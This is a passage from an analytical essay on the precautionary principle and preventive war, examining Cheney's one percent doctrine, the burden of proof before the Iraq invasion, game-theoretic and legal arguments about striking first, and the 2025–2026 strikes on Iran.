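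Blair also described a warning, received during the war, of a major attack on Heathrow airport. He sent more police, and critics called it hype. A year later he still didn't know whether the police had foiled a plot or there had never been one. He asked his listeners whether they would rather he acted and turned out to be wrong, or did nothing and hoped. Most people would want the police at Heathrow, because extra police do little harm and even a very small probability of attack justifies them. Someone can therefore agree with Blair about Heathrow without agreeing with him about Iraq.

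In *The Precautionary Principle*, the political theorist David Runciman (2004) read Blair's speech as a pure case of precautionary reasoning. Runciman thinks the principle really means that it is better to be sorry but safe, rather than the usual "better safe than sorry". On that reasoning, Blair could be wrong about the weapons and still defend the invasion, because wrongly assuming there were no weapons would have been so much worse. Runciman also noted that Blair said this was "not a time to err on the side of caution", although the rest of the speech argued for caution. He concluded that an argument recommending both caution and its opposite can justify anything.

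That criticism is a little harsh, because Blair clearly meant that delay was the bigger danger. But to show this, he would have had to compare the dangers of delay with those of war, and he treated the violence then occurring in Iraq as a sign of the terrorists' determination rather than as a harm caused by the invasion.

### Would a careful version have allowed it?

The French economist Olivier Godard objected that the war in Iraq does not fit the more sophisticated versions of the precautionary principle. He cited the European Commission's policy statement of February 2000, which requires officials who invoke precaution to analyse the risk scientifically, keep their measures proportionate and provisional, and weigh benefits against costs. An invasion would be difficult to make provisional. Stern and Wiener reply that they are comparing the war with the more aggressive versions, which lack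 these safeguards, and that they want governments to add the missing analysis to counter-terrorism.

McLean, Patterson and Williams, in *Risk assessment, policy-making and the limits of knowledge*, are closer to Godard. They understand the principle as a way of accepting and managing risk, with responses in proportion to the danger and no attempt to reach zero. Cheney's rule looks to them like an attempt to eliminate risk altogether, and they accuse it of "an exceptional lack of analytical sophistication". (They misremember his remark as being about an Iranian bomb, which doesn't affect the point.)

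The disagreement is mostly about what should be called the precautionary principle. None of the participants thinks the war received the analysis it needed. Cheney's rule doesn't satisfy even the mildest version of the principle, the Rio Declaration's, which calls for cost-effective measures. An official who treats a one percent threat as certain will misjudge which measures are cost-effective.

### Who has to prove what

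A government that strikes first in self-defence has traditionally had to show that its enemy was about to attack. During the 1990s the United States and the UN likewise had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before taking further action. Bush and Blair shifted the burden of proof to Iraq. "The burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein," said Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, in December 2002. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, built his February 2003 speech to the Security Council around the same idea, and Canada's foreign minister said the speech transferred the burden from Washington to Saddam.

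There was a decent case for putting the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq knew what it had and the inspectors didn't. Regulators ask chemical companies to test their own products for the same reason. Saddam had also used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqis. Blair stressed that Iraq had defied demands to disarm for twelve years and that a UN resolution required it to make a full declaration. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under Bill Clinton, also thought the burden was on Iraq and said everybody believed it.

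But Iraq could hardly have met that burden. Stern and Wiener observe that if Saddam had handed over some weapons, he would have aroused suspicion that he was hiding more, and if he had said he had none, he would have seemed to be stonewalling. UN inspectors returned in 2002 and found no weapons, but American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, later complained that his team had said only that Iraq could not answer all their questions, but that the Bush administration took "unaccounted for" to mean "existing".

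Some arithmetic shows how much a clean inspection ought to count. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that each inspection would miss them half the time. Imagine 300 such countries, 100 with weapons and 200 without. The first inspection finds weapons in 50 countries and comes back clean in the other 250, of which 50 are armed. The chance that a country with one clean inspection has weapons is therefore 50 in 250, or 20 percent. A second clean inspection leaves 25 armed countries among 225, or 11 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance at the start and *m* is the chance that an inspection misses weapons that are there, the chance after *n* clean inspections is:

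*pₙ = p·mⁿ / (p·mⁿ + 1 − p)*

After the third, fourth and fifth clean inspections, the probability that the weapons exist is about 5.9, 3.0 and 1.5 percent, and it falls below one percent, to 0.8, only after the sixth. Someone who follows Cheney's rule literally would treat the weapons as certain after the fifth inspection, as he did before the first, even though that probability has fallen by more than 95 percent.

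The arithmetic shows that failing to find weapons is evidence that there are none, provided that the inspectors had some chance of finding them. Advocates of precaution like to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Benjamin Friedman, a security scholar then at MIT, also corrects this claim in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), and adds that absence of evidence still isn't proof.

The example assumes that every inspection has a fresh chance of success. Suppose instead that one armed country in ten has put its weapons where the inspectors will never look. Then ten of the 300 countries will pass every inspection along with the 200 innocent ones, so the chance that a country that passes has hidden weapons never falls below ten in 210, or nearly five percent. An innocent government could admit inspectors forever and still not get below Cheney's one percent threshold. Better inspections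 help more than additional ones. If inspectors could go anywhere and question scientists freely, and missed weapons only one time in ten, two clean inspections would be enough. Blair's complaint that Iraq was withholding its scientists was therefore reasonable, and putting the burden of proof on a suspect can be a useful way to make it cooperate.

Cheney's one percent referred to the chance of a bomb in the hands of al-Qaeda, and a hidden stockpile in Iraq is several steps short of that. If Iraqi weapons, supposing they existed, had a three percent chance of being used in a terrorist attack, the overall chance of such an attack would start at one percent, and a single clean inspection would cut it to 0.6 percent.

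McLean and colleagues describe another way to apply the principle, which puts the burden of proof on the other side. The Wingspread Declaration places that burden on the proponent of a risky activity, and in 2003 the United States was the proponent of preventive war. On this view, Washington had to convince sceptics such as France and Germany that an invasion would be safe and would work. In European environmental policy, public bodies settle disputes about when the principle applies. The Bush administration recognised no such body above itself, so it both proposed the war and decided who had to prove what. Either side would have struggled to meet the burden, so assigning it did much to decide the outcome, and the principle has no rule for assigning it.

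### Why strong precaution forbids everything

The same difficulty lies behind Sunstein's charge that strong precaution is paralysing, since there are risks on all sides. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who will die without them. If a country bans nuclear power, it will probably burn more coal. Even a rule with no such side effects costs money, and poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cites, without vouching for them, estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million spent, or for every $50 million, with one of the most careful studies at $15 million.

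His example is a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved perhaps a hundred lives annually, or perhaps six. By one disputed estimate, every $15 million of such expense causes one death, so the limit would also kill about 13 people a year. A regulator who must avoid every plausible risk of death could neither adopt the limit nor reject it. By the same estimate, the $75 billion that Mueller and Stewart counted in extra yearly counter-terrorism spending would cause 5,000 deaths a year. That number deserves little trust, but it shows why a government can't call security spending harmless just because no one sees the victims.

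Runciman accepts Sunstein's objection but thinks there was a better argument for the war, which did not need the precautionary principle. Nobody could say whether al-Qaeda was most likely to get a nuclear weapon from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan. But officials could be fairly sure that fighting Iraq was less dangerous than fighting either of the others, and that fighting it while it was weak was less dangerous than waiting. According to the journalist Peter Stothard, Blair liked to answer the question "why Saddam?" in private with "Because we can." Runciman believes Blair couldn't say this in public because he would then have had to show that he had weighed what might go wrong, including the warnings he had received that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. The argument also fails to establish that any of these wars was worth fighting, even if Iraq was the least dangerous.

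In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still defends precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. He does so partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where officials can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. His main example is climate change, but he also applies the principle to terrorism.

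Sunstein's approach would permit many measures against terrorism. He had already written in 2002 that, on reasonable assumptions, reducing the risk of attack was worth the high cost even if the probability was low. A government following him could spend heavily on guarding nuclear material or searching cargo, and could certainly send Tenet to Pakistan. Where nobody can estimate the odds, it could give the worst case more weight than a best guess would. But it could not treat a one percent chance as a certainty, because expected value weights each harm by its probability.

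Sunstein's narrower precautionary principle also requires officials to consider the worst case that a precaution could cause, because he wants them to weigh the various risks against each other. Stern and Wiener list some precautions that the Bush administration did not take, such as interning everyone from a suspect ethnic group or waging preventive war on Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. Strong precaution could easily recommend all of these. Sunstein's principle would rule out attacking Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons, because war, like terrorism, could lead to a nuclear catastrophe. Whether it would have ruled out attacking Iraq depends on the estimates of risk, but supporters of the invasion would at least have had to estimate the risks of its aftermath.

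### Why terrorism and not the climate?

Bush had opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because of the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions. His administration's head of regulatory policy called the precautionary principle a mythical concept, like a unicorn. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2008) wrote in *The one per cent doctrine* that even the most determined denier must put the chance of man-made global warming above one in a hundred. Anonymous Liberal joked that on this subject the administration had a "ninety-nine percent doctrine", under which officials assume that a threat with a 99 percent chance of happening won't happen.

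A defender can answer that Cheney was speaking only about enemies with terrible weapons. But Anonymous Liberal also found that the government wasn't applying the rule where it should have. More than four years after Cheney's remark, officials still inspected very few of the shipping containers entering American ports, the most likely route for a smuggled bomb, and the government had done even less to protect chemical and nuclear plants. He wondered if the government dropped the doctrine whenever businesses disliked a precaution.

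This supports Kevin Drum's suspicion that something other than the rule decided the administration's policy. It doesn't show that the rule is wrong, since people can apply a sound rule inconsistently. Friedman thinks political preference decided the policy. He argues that hawks and doves differ over which dangers they will accept, not how much danger. For example, a hawk who won't risk withdrawing troops from South Korea accepts the risk that those troops might be needed more elsewhere.

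Runciman rejects the argument that the two cases differ simply because precaution against Iraq meant dropping bombs on innocent people, while precaution against warming means using less energy. Slower growth also causes deaths, especially in poor countries, so both policies might sacrifice people for nothing if the danger turned out not to be real. But governments can tighten or relax emissions limits as the science changes, as Godard's provisional measures require, and they cannot do this with an invasion.

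Sunstein's explanation for such inconsistency is psychological. People worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and when an outcome is frightening enough, they ignore its probability. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions out of all proportion to the danger, and some, such as extra driving, probably made them less safe. Stern and Wiener apply this to September 11. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, so aviation had not been a priority. After the attacks, the public would support drastic measures, even if the probability of such an attack was roughly what it had been since 1993. Climate change had produced no comparable event. Precautions against it also cost money immediately but bring benefits decades later, and Sunstein expects politicians to postpone precautions of that kind.

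Vivid memories of the attacks explain why Americans overall cared more about terrorism, but not why left and right took opposite sides. In September 2002 Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the UN General Assembly if there were "new and definite findings" to justify a war. Greens usually call such a demand obstruction when it comes from companies that sell genetically modified food. Stern and Wiener observe that the right tends to favour precaution in national security and oppose it on the environment, while the left does the reverse. They want both sides to judge each measure by its consequences. Both sides had seen the same attacks on television, so Friedman's explanation, political preferences, accounts for the split better than vivid memories do.

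The best reply on behalf of the administration is that terrorism is different because an enemy intends the harm. Blair said that the men who killed 3,000 people on September 11 would have rejoiced at killing 300,000, and that terrorists were watching for any weakening of will. An attacker can also switch from a guarded airport to a railway station, so it may be better to pursue the group than to protect its possible targets one by one. Friedman grants that security threats are harder to predict than most environmental ones, and usually more sudden and catastrophic, but he denies that this allows a government to ignore what its defences cost.

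The reply is much stronger for the campfire in Kandahar than for Iraq. McLean and colleagues note that nobody doubted what al-Qaeda wanted, only what it could do. Saddam's intentions were in question, because the case for war depended on his using such weapons against the West or giving them to people who would. Unlike the sea level, an enemy with intentions can also be provoked by force or encouraged by weakness, so officials who cite his malice as a reason to act have to estimate how he will react.

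## When could a small chance of attack justify striking first?

A government can argue for striking first without treating a small chance of attack as a certainty. The argument has four premises. An attack with a nuclear or biological weapon would kill an enormous number of people. The people planning it are willing to die, so the threat of retaliation won't stop them. It may come without warning. The enemy will be stronger next year, so a war that would do limited damage now may be ruinous later. If all four premises are true, even a one percent chance of attack could exceed the break-even probability, above which striking first is expected to do less harm than waiting.

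John Yoo, a law professor who had been a Justice Department lawyer under Bush, proposed in *Using Force* (2004) that the right of self-defence should depend less on whether an attack is imminent and more on how much harm it might do and how probable it is. Under this approach, a small chance of a catastrophic attack could justify striking first. He thought that lawyers had largely borrowed the imminence requirement from criminal law, and that it makes little sense between states because a state that expects an attack next month cannot go to the police, as a person could. Yoo also suggests weighing how force would help or harm the stability of the international system, a public good that the United States and its allies arguably provide. This standard would make it easier for an American government to justify an attack.

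Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, reached a similar view. In *Preventive War*, Posner (2004) denies that imminence should be an absolute condition of going to war. He writes that a rational government compares the costs of fighting with the costs of the attack that fighting would prevent. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, quotes Posner's example of an enemy that has a 50 percent chance of attacking once it has finished a military build-up. The attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50, which the victim can reduce to 20 at some further cost. On these figures, a preventive war that removed the threat altogether would be worth fighting if it cost less than that further cost plus the remaining 20.

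Posner includes the probability of attack in his calculation, while Cheney's rule, read literally, leaves it out. He points out that this probability is always below one in a preventive war, because the enemy might have changed its mind. He concedes that the likelihood and size of a distant attack are hard to estimate, citing the failure to find weapons in Iraq, but he doesn't think this difficulty is a compelling argument against preventive war.

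Posner applies the same reasoning to very improbable catastrophes, where the difficulty is much worse. A one percent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 deaths, while a one in 100,000 chance is an expected loss of ten, and an official may have no good way to tell which probability is closer to the truth. Healy, a sociologist, complained that Posner confidently "slaps probabilities on things" to justify a policy. Posner also counts costs and benefits "to the nation". He means this broadly, but a government that took it to exclude foreign deaths would see little harm in almost any war against a weak country.

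### How good are the premises?

A nuclear explosion in a city would be an enormous loss, but a preventive war usually aims to stop a government from getting a weapon, and getting one does not itself kill anyone. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, a 2004 Cato Institute paper, Record insists on distinguishing between having such weapons and using them. The chance of an attack is therefore smaller than the chance that the enemy gets the weapon.

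Some enemies are hard to deter. Stern and Wiener note that a group with no territory is hard to deter because nobody knows whom to threaten, and that suicide bombers don't fear death, though they may fear a damaged reputation or being shut out of heaven. Record agrees that deterrence is inadequate against al-Qaeda. But al-Qaeda was already at war with the United States, which therefore didn't need a theory of preventive war to justify striking it. The theory was for governments that hadn't attacked, and they have cities, armies and their own survival to lose. According to Record, no "rogue state" has ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy capable of devastating retaliation. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, but it didn't use them on Israel, Saudi Arabia or the American-led coalition in the crisis of 1990–91, which Record attributes partly to American nuclear weapons.

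*Preemption in Iraq*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, argued that Saddam Hussein did not appear to respond to American ideas of deterrence and took risks that most senior American officials would consider reckless. Record can't rule this out, because when deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and nobody can prove why. He also recalls how badly Lyndon Johnson's advisers misjudged North Vietnam in 1965, when they thought that bombing would force it to submit. The evidence therefore supports deterrence against governments in general but leaves some doubt about any particular ruler. A terrorist attack would also require the ruler to be willing to give his most valuable weapons to people he doesn't control, and to expect that nobody will trace them back to him.

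Waiting until a threat is imminent is more dangerous if an attack could come without warning. Before the Iraq war, the British government said that Iraqi forces could deploy weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. But a first strike is less useful against hidden weapons. Officials who don't know whether an enemy has weapons are unlikely to know where they are, so bombing may miss them, and an invasion may give the enemy a reason to use them.

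Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, made the most influential argument that waiting lets a threat grow. Before the invasion of Iraq, he argued that containment was failing and that Saddam would eventually get a nuclear weapon, so the choice was between war now and a later war against a nuclear-armed Iraq. CSBA had similar worries because sanctions had been eroding before September 2001 and it was unclear whether the new inspections, which depended on a show of American force, could last. It thought the case for war was strong but warned that an invasion might distract from the fight against terrorism or even increase attacks on the United States.

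Pollack had reasons for thinking a later war likely, but his choice of "war now or war later" leaves out the possibility of no war at all. Suppose that war now would kill 10,000 people and war later would kill 50,000. If the later war is certain, fighting now saves 40,000 lives. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the later war will be necessary, waiting leads to 5,000 expected deaths, half as many as fighting now. Expected deaths are equal when the chance is 20 percent.

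American officials have heard this argument before, for preventive war against the Soviet Union and Mao's China. Record quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who observes that those arguments "proved terribly wrong". Both countries built large nuclear arsenals, and neither attacked the United States. Two cases don't prove that waiting is safe, since luck may have played a part, but both enemies were far stronger than Iraq.

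### When an enemy may be arming in secret

Political scientists have a formal theory of why a growing threat can lead to war. War damages both sides, so both should normally prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. A settlement may fail if one side is about to become much stronger, because that side can't credibly promise not to demand more later, which theorists call a commitment problem. The other side may then decide to fight while it can still win.

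*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) adds that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and there is peace. If a government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon is being built.

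If a war is sure to stop the weapon, the break-even probability for attacking is the losses from the war divided by the damage the weapon would do to the stronger state's position. If the losses would be 20 and the damage 1,000, the break-even probability is two percent. A rational government can therefore attack on very weak suspicion when the weapon would shift power greatly and the losses from war would be small.

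The rival also has to choose whether to build a weapon. Suppose that a finished weapon would be worth 100 to it, that a programme costs ten, and that the stronger state cannot detect the programme. If the stronger state never attacked without proof, the rival would build the weapon. If the rival always built it, the stronger state would always attack, and the rival would have wasted its money. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The rival builds the weapon two percent of the time, which gives the stronger state no reason to prefer attacking to waiting. The stronger state attacks 90 percent of the time, which leaves the rival a one in ten chance of gaining 100 if it builds, just enough on average to cover the cost of the programme. Because the stronger state attacks without knowing whether the rival is building, on average 98 of every 100 wars are against a country that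 was building nothing.

No government decides at random like this, and real ones usually have some evidence. But in the example, military superiority has an unpleasant side effect. When war costs little, the threat of it deters most rivals from arming, so most of the countries that come under suspicion are innocent. If the war cost 200 instead of 20, the rival would build the weapon 20 percent of the time, and 80 wars in 100 would be mistaken instead of 98.

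Even imperfect inspections can change the outcome. Suppose that they would detect a programme half the time, that the stronger state attacks only when they do, and that the rival would lose 100 in a war. If the rival builds, it is equally likely to gain or lose 100, and the programme uses up ten either way. The rival therefore does better not to build, and the stronger state has no reason to attack.

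The probability that justifies striking first depends heavily on how much harm the war would do. Suppose the expected harm from the weapon, if it exists, is 1,000, and a leader believes the harm from a war would be 20 when it would really be 200. He thinks a two percent chance that the weapon exists is enough to attack, when he should wait for 20 percent. If he attacks at five percent, he expects the war to do 20 in harm and prevent an expected 50, but it does 200. If the war would do more than 1,000, he shouldn't attack even if he is sure that the weapon exists. Leaders who overestimate their own armies will often make this mistake, and it will lead them into the wars that look easiest.

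*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of this kind predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift. Real states must estimate this from past and present capabilities, and they keep revising their estimates. In the paper's model, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer. On the other hand, the simple example leaves out a danger that Healy (2004) raises against Posner in *Invading the Moon*. The enemy may reason the same way and attack first because it expects to be attacked. A country that faces a 90 percent chance of invasion has little reason to hold back any weapons it does have.

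### What does the law allow?

The traditional legal test for striking first comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Most lawyers take this to mean that a state may strike first only if an attack is imminent.

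Oakley (2020), a US Army lawyer, argues that the test is necessity. In his view, the imminence of a threat matters but isn't decisive, and any force must be neither unreasonable nor excessive. This could permit an attack on a more distant threat if there would be no later chance to stop it. But a strict necessity test also forbids some attacks that Yoo's weighing of probability and harm might allow. For example, force isn't necessary if inspections or negotiations could still work.

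The United Nations Charter of 1945 bans the use of force between states, with few exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, a state has to wait until it is attacked. Many lawyers think that the older right to forestall an imminent attack survived, and Record gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt and its allies as an example. The Bush administration claimed a much broader right, which is the nearest thing in law to Cheney's remark. Just Security, a website on law and national security, describes the administration's position as allowing force before a threat is "fully formed" and even when the probability of an attack is "relatively low", and calls this untenable.

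Lawyers have not settled the question. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of the Use of Force in International Law*, concludes that the rules on timing are still evolving, particularly for terrorist groups and weapons of mass destruction. The Federalist Society announced Yoo as a speaker at its *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum*, a panel on whether a lower threshold for force would make the world safer. Critics usually object that a lower threshold would give aggressors a pretext.

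After the invasion of Iraq, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked a High-Level Panel to look at the problem. In its report of December 2004, the panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack. If a threat is not imminent, it said, a government with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise force. The panel thought the risk to world order was too great for states to decide such cases alone. "Allowing one to so act is to allow all," it wrote. It also wanted the Council to ask whether using force was likely to have worse consequences than doing nothing.

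Defenders of early force reply that the Council may not act. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the threat. The panel answered that if the Council refuses, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and for considering force again later. This answer is good when everyone can see how far away the threat is, but weaker when a weapons programme is secret, because nobody knows how much time is left. But secrecy also makes an attack on an innocent country likely, so a government most needs someone else to check its evidence in these cases.

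### A rule against preventive war

The Australian economist John Quiggin defends a similar rule without relying on the law. In *Consequentialism for beginners*, written as John Q (2004), he broadly accepts Posner's view that a government should judge an action by its probable consequences, and he grants that perfectly rational leaders would do best to decide each case separately. But he argues that real leaders tend to overestimate their own competence and the malice of foreigners, so they will judge too many wars to be worth fighting. A rule against starting wars should therefore produce better results than case-by-case calculation. Quiggin makes an exception for clear and imminent threats.

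As a historical example, Posner suggested that a war to overthrow Hitler would have been an appropriate response when German troops reoccupied the Rhineland in 1936. Quiggin replies that this isn't clear even with hindsight, and that nobody could have justified such a war on what was known at the time. Germans thought the treaty Hitler had broken was grossly unfair, and an invasion could easily have failed. Quiggin thinks Britain and France should have made their stand two years later, at Munich. Still, the rule would have forbidden a war in 1936 even if that war had been certain to save tens of millions of lives. A supporter of the rule has to accept this and argue that it prevents many more bad wars than good ones.

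Eve Garrard, commenting on the post, objected that overconfidence also affects the decision not to fight, and mentioned the world's inaction in Rwanda and Darfur. Quiggin answered this kind of objection the next day in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004). People always overlook some possible outcomes of a choice, and surprises are mostly unpleasant, so the less they understand an option, the more they overrate it. The results of waiting a few months are fairly easy to describe, since the threat will either grow or fade, and at worst the government will have to fight later on less favourable terms. The results of a war are much harder to foresee.

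Quiggin's example is March 2003, when Bush and Blair could have let the UN inspectors finish their work. Supporters of immediate war said that the troops couldn't invade in summer or stay on standby in Kuwait for so long. Quiggin finds these reasons absurdly trivial in retrospect.

Will Ambrosini, an economics student, replied that Bush saw the status quo as the uncertain option, because Saddam might have unknown links to terrorists. This argument has some force if an enemy might finish a hidden weapon during the months of waiting. It had much less force in March 2003, when inspectors were in Iraq and gathering new evidence each month.

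### The strikes on Iran

Iran is a harder test of these arguments, because its nuclear programme was real. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that Iran had kept the ability to build a bomb quickly without building one, partly to deter attack. During the regional conflict after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. As Iran's other defences weakened in 2024, the programme attracted attack instead of deterring it.

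Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), which strongly opposes the later war, says the two countries had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. But it also says Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and probably warheads within six months. An attacker could reasonably fear that Iran would finish a bomb before other countries could stop it.

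The strikes severely damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and probably put them out of action. About 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, appears to have survived, although President Trump announced that the nuclear sites were "completely destroyed". Most of this uranium is probably in tunnels at Esfahan that are too deep for the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb, so the United States hit the entrances instead. Some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, probably survived too, and so did the knowledge of how to make a bomb. International inspectors had planned to visit another enrichment plant, at Esfahan, on 13 June, but cancelled when Israel attacked. In early 2026 they still didn't know its exact location or condition.

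According to the Arms Control Association, Iran would have needed longer to build a bomb after these strikes than before them. But Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, which left outsiders with less information about its nuclear program. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, states are most likely to launch another preventive attack against a rival that nobody can inspect.

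The second attack came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a much wider war. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and some 40 other senior figures. Kellman and Amiri (2026), in *Former Trump official on White House’s ‘challenge’ with standard practice of agreeing*, collected the reasons American officials gave during the first week. None of the officials they quote offered a probability. Trump said that without the attack "you would have had a nuclear war." The White House cited "the president's feeling, based on fact," that Iran posed an imminent and direct threat. Administration officials privately told congressional staff that American intelligence did not suggest Iran was preparing to strike first.

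Rafael Grossi, the head of the nuclear watchdog, said he saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons, and answered "no" when CNN asked if Iran was days or weeks from a bomb. An unnamed American official called Iran's nuclear ambitions the ultimate threat and its conventional missiles the short-term one. The war was therefore preventive as far as the bomb was concerned.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, did make a pre-emptive argument. He said that Israel was going to attack Iran, that Iran would then retaliate against American forces, and that striking first would reduce American casualties. If he was right, the danger to the troops was imminent. But that danger depended on an attack by an ally that had been planning with the Pentagon for weeks, and Trump said that he might have forced Israel to act. The United States could at least have tried to restrain Israel, so it is difficult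 to say that it had no choice of means. It was also negotiating with Iran. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said the day before the attack that a deal was "within our reach", though American officials later said that Iran hadn't been serious.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made an argument closer to Pollack's. He said Iran was building missiles and drones as a conventional shield behind which it could pursue nuclear blackmail. If so, a later war would have been much more damaging. Iran was reportedly making 100 missiles a month, which gave his concern some basis. Trump's claim that Iran's missiles would soon reach the United States had weaker support. In 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency had estimated that Iran might need until 2035 or longer to build a force of up to 60 intercontinental missiles, if it decided to try. An American estimate from 1999 had forecast that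 Iran would pose such a missile threat to the United States by 2015, but it never did.

Supporters of the war thought waiting would have been worse. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said the consequences of inaction "could have been devastating". Critics in the Stimson Center's *Experts React* called the war premeditated and preventive, and doubted that bombing could change the regime. They also warned that other governments would conclude it is safer to get a bomb before negotiating. They noted how little the administration talked of overthrowing North Korea's rulers. If they are right, the war may have increased several nuclear dangers while reducing one.

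Iran responded within hours with missile attacks on Israel and on American bases around the Gulf. Nobody can know how many Americans would have died if Iran had been responding to Israel alone, so Rubio's claim is hard to test. The June strikes set Iran's programme back, but eight months later Israel and the United States cited the same programme when they went to war with Iran again. A government that expects a strike only to delay an enemy should also consider the harm and expense of the next strike.

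## How far did the doctrine lead to the Iraq war?

The United States invaded Iraq sixteen months after the CIA told Cheney about the campfire meeting in Afghanistan, in which Iraq had no part. Suskind wrote that Cheney's rule framed American policy for years, and the rule is easily read as an explanation of the war. That explanation could mean that the doctrine caused the war, that it lowered the standard of evidence officials applied to Iraq's weapons, or that it gave them a way to justify the war after no weapons turned up. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

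### From the briefing to the invasion

Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant who led Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, set out much of the sequence of events in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016).

- **November 2001:** Cheney makes his remark about a one percent chance.
- **Early December 2001:** American policy begins to shift towards action on Iraq. Blair, who had urged Bush not to be hasty, suggests a "clever strategy" for regime change, meaning the removal of Saddam's government.
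- **29 January 2002:** Bush tells Congress, in a speech quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, "I will not wait on events, while dangers gather."
- **April 2002:** Blair visits Bush in Texas. The formal policy is still containment, but Britain has begun contingency planning for an invasion.
- **28 July 2002:** Blair writes to Bush that he will be with him "whatever".
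- **26 August 2002:** Cheney says in Nashville that there is no doubt Iraq has WMD.
- **7 September 2002:** Bush decides to take the issue to the United Nations.
- **October 2002:** American intelligence agencies complete a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, and Congress authorises force.
- **8 November 2002:** The Security Council gives Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Inspectors return later that month.
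- **December 2002:** Bush decides that inspections will not achieve the desired result and that the United States will act early in 2003.
- **5 February 2003:** Powell presents the American case to the Security Council.
- **20 March 2003:** The invasion begins, after Washington and London fail to win majority support for a further resolution.

American policy began to shift towards Iraq within weeks of Cheney's remark. This timing is consistent with the remark having influenced the shift, but also with the September 11 attacks having led to both.

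### Did the doctrine cause the war?

Suskind's argument depends on Cheney's power. He told The American Prospect that Cheney was in large measure running American foreign policy and that many policy debates ended with him. If so, Cheney's view of small chances mattered more than almost anyone's. Fear also made people quicker to suspect threats. Suskind told PBS NewsHour that in November 2001 the government feared a second wave of attacks. Blair described a similar change in himself to a British committee that reviewed the intelligence in 2004, saying that after September 11 "you have to change your mindset", in a passage quoted by Stern and Wiener.

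Bush and Cheney expressed the same fear in their speeches. In October 2002 Bush said the country could not wait for "the smoking gun that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". He meant that the first conclusive evidence of a nuclear weapon might be its explosion. Like Cheney's remark, this is an argument for acting without proof. Cheney had made a similar argument that August, when he told a veterans' convention that intelligence was "an uncertain business" and that "the risks of inaction are far greater than the risk of action" (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002).

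Cheney illustrated the uncertainty with a story from his time as defence secretary. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the government's top analysts told him that Saddam was at least five and perhaps ten years away from a nuclear weapon. After the war it turned out that he had been perhaps a year away. The story is broadly accurate. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong with the intelligence on Iraq. According to its *Case Study*, the agencies estimated in November 1990 that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s, and the size of the programme they discovered after the war influenced their judgments for years.

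This helps to explain why Cheney distrusted a reassuring "probably not" from an analyst. But it also weakens the case that his November 2001 remark changed anything, because he had learned to distrust such answers about Iraq a decade earlier. The remark may have expressed an attitude he already held rather than started a new policy.

The rest of the Nashville speech is harder to reconcile with a one percent doctrine. Cheney said three times that there was "no doubt" about Saddam, claiming that he had weapons of mass destruction, that he was amassing them to use against America and its friends, and that his ambitions would lead to confrontations with his neighbours. Three days later, according to *Cheney Warns of Threat from Saddam Hussein's Regime* (2002), he told Korean War veterans in San Antonio that there was no doubt about the weapons. Cheney was claiming certainty, whereas an official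 openly applying the rule would have said that nobody knew whether Iraq had such weapons and that the country couldn't risk waiting to find out.

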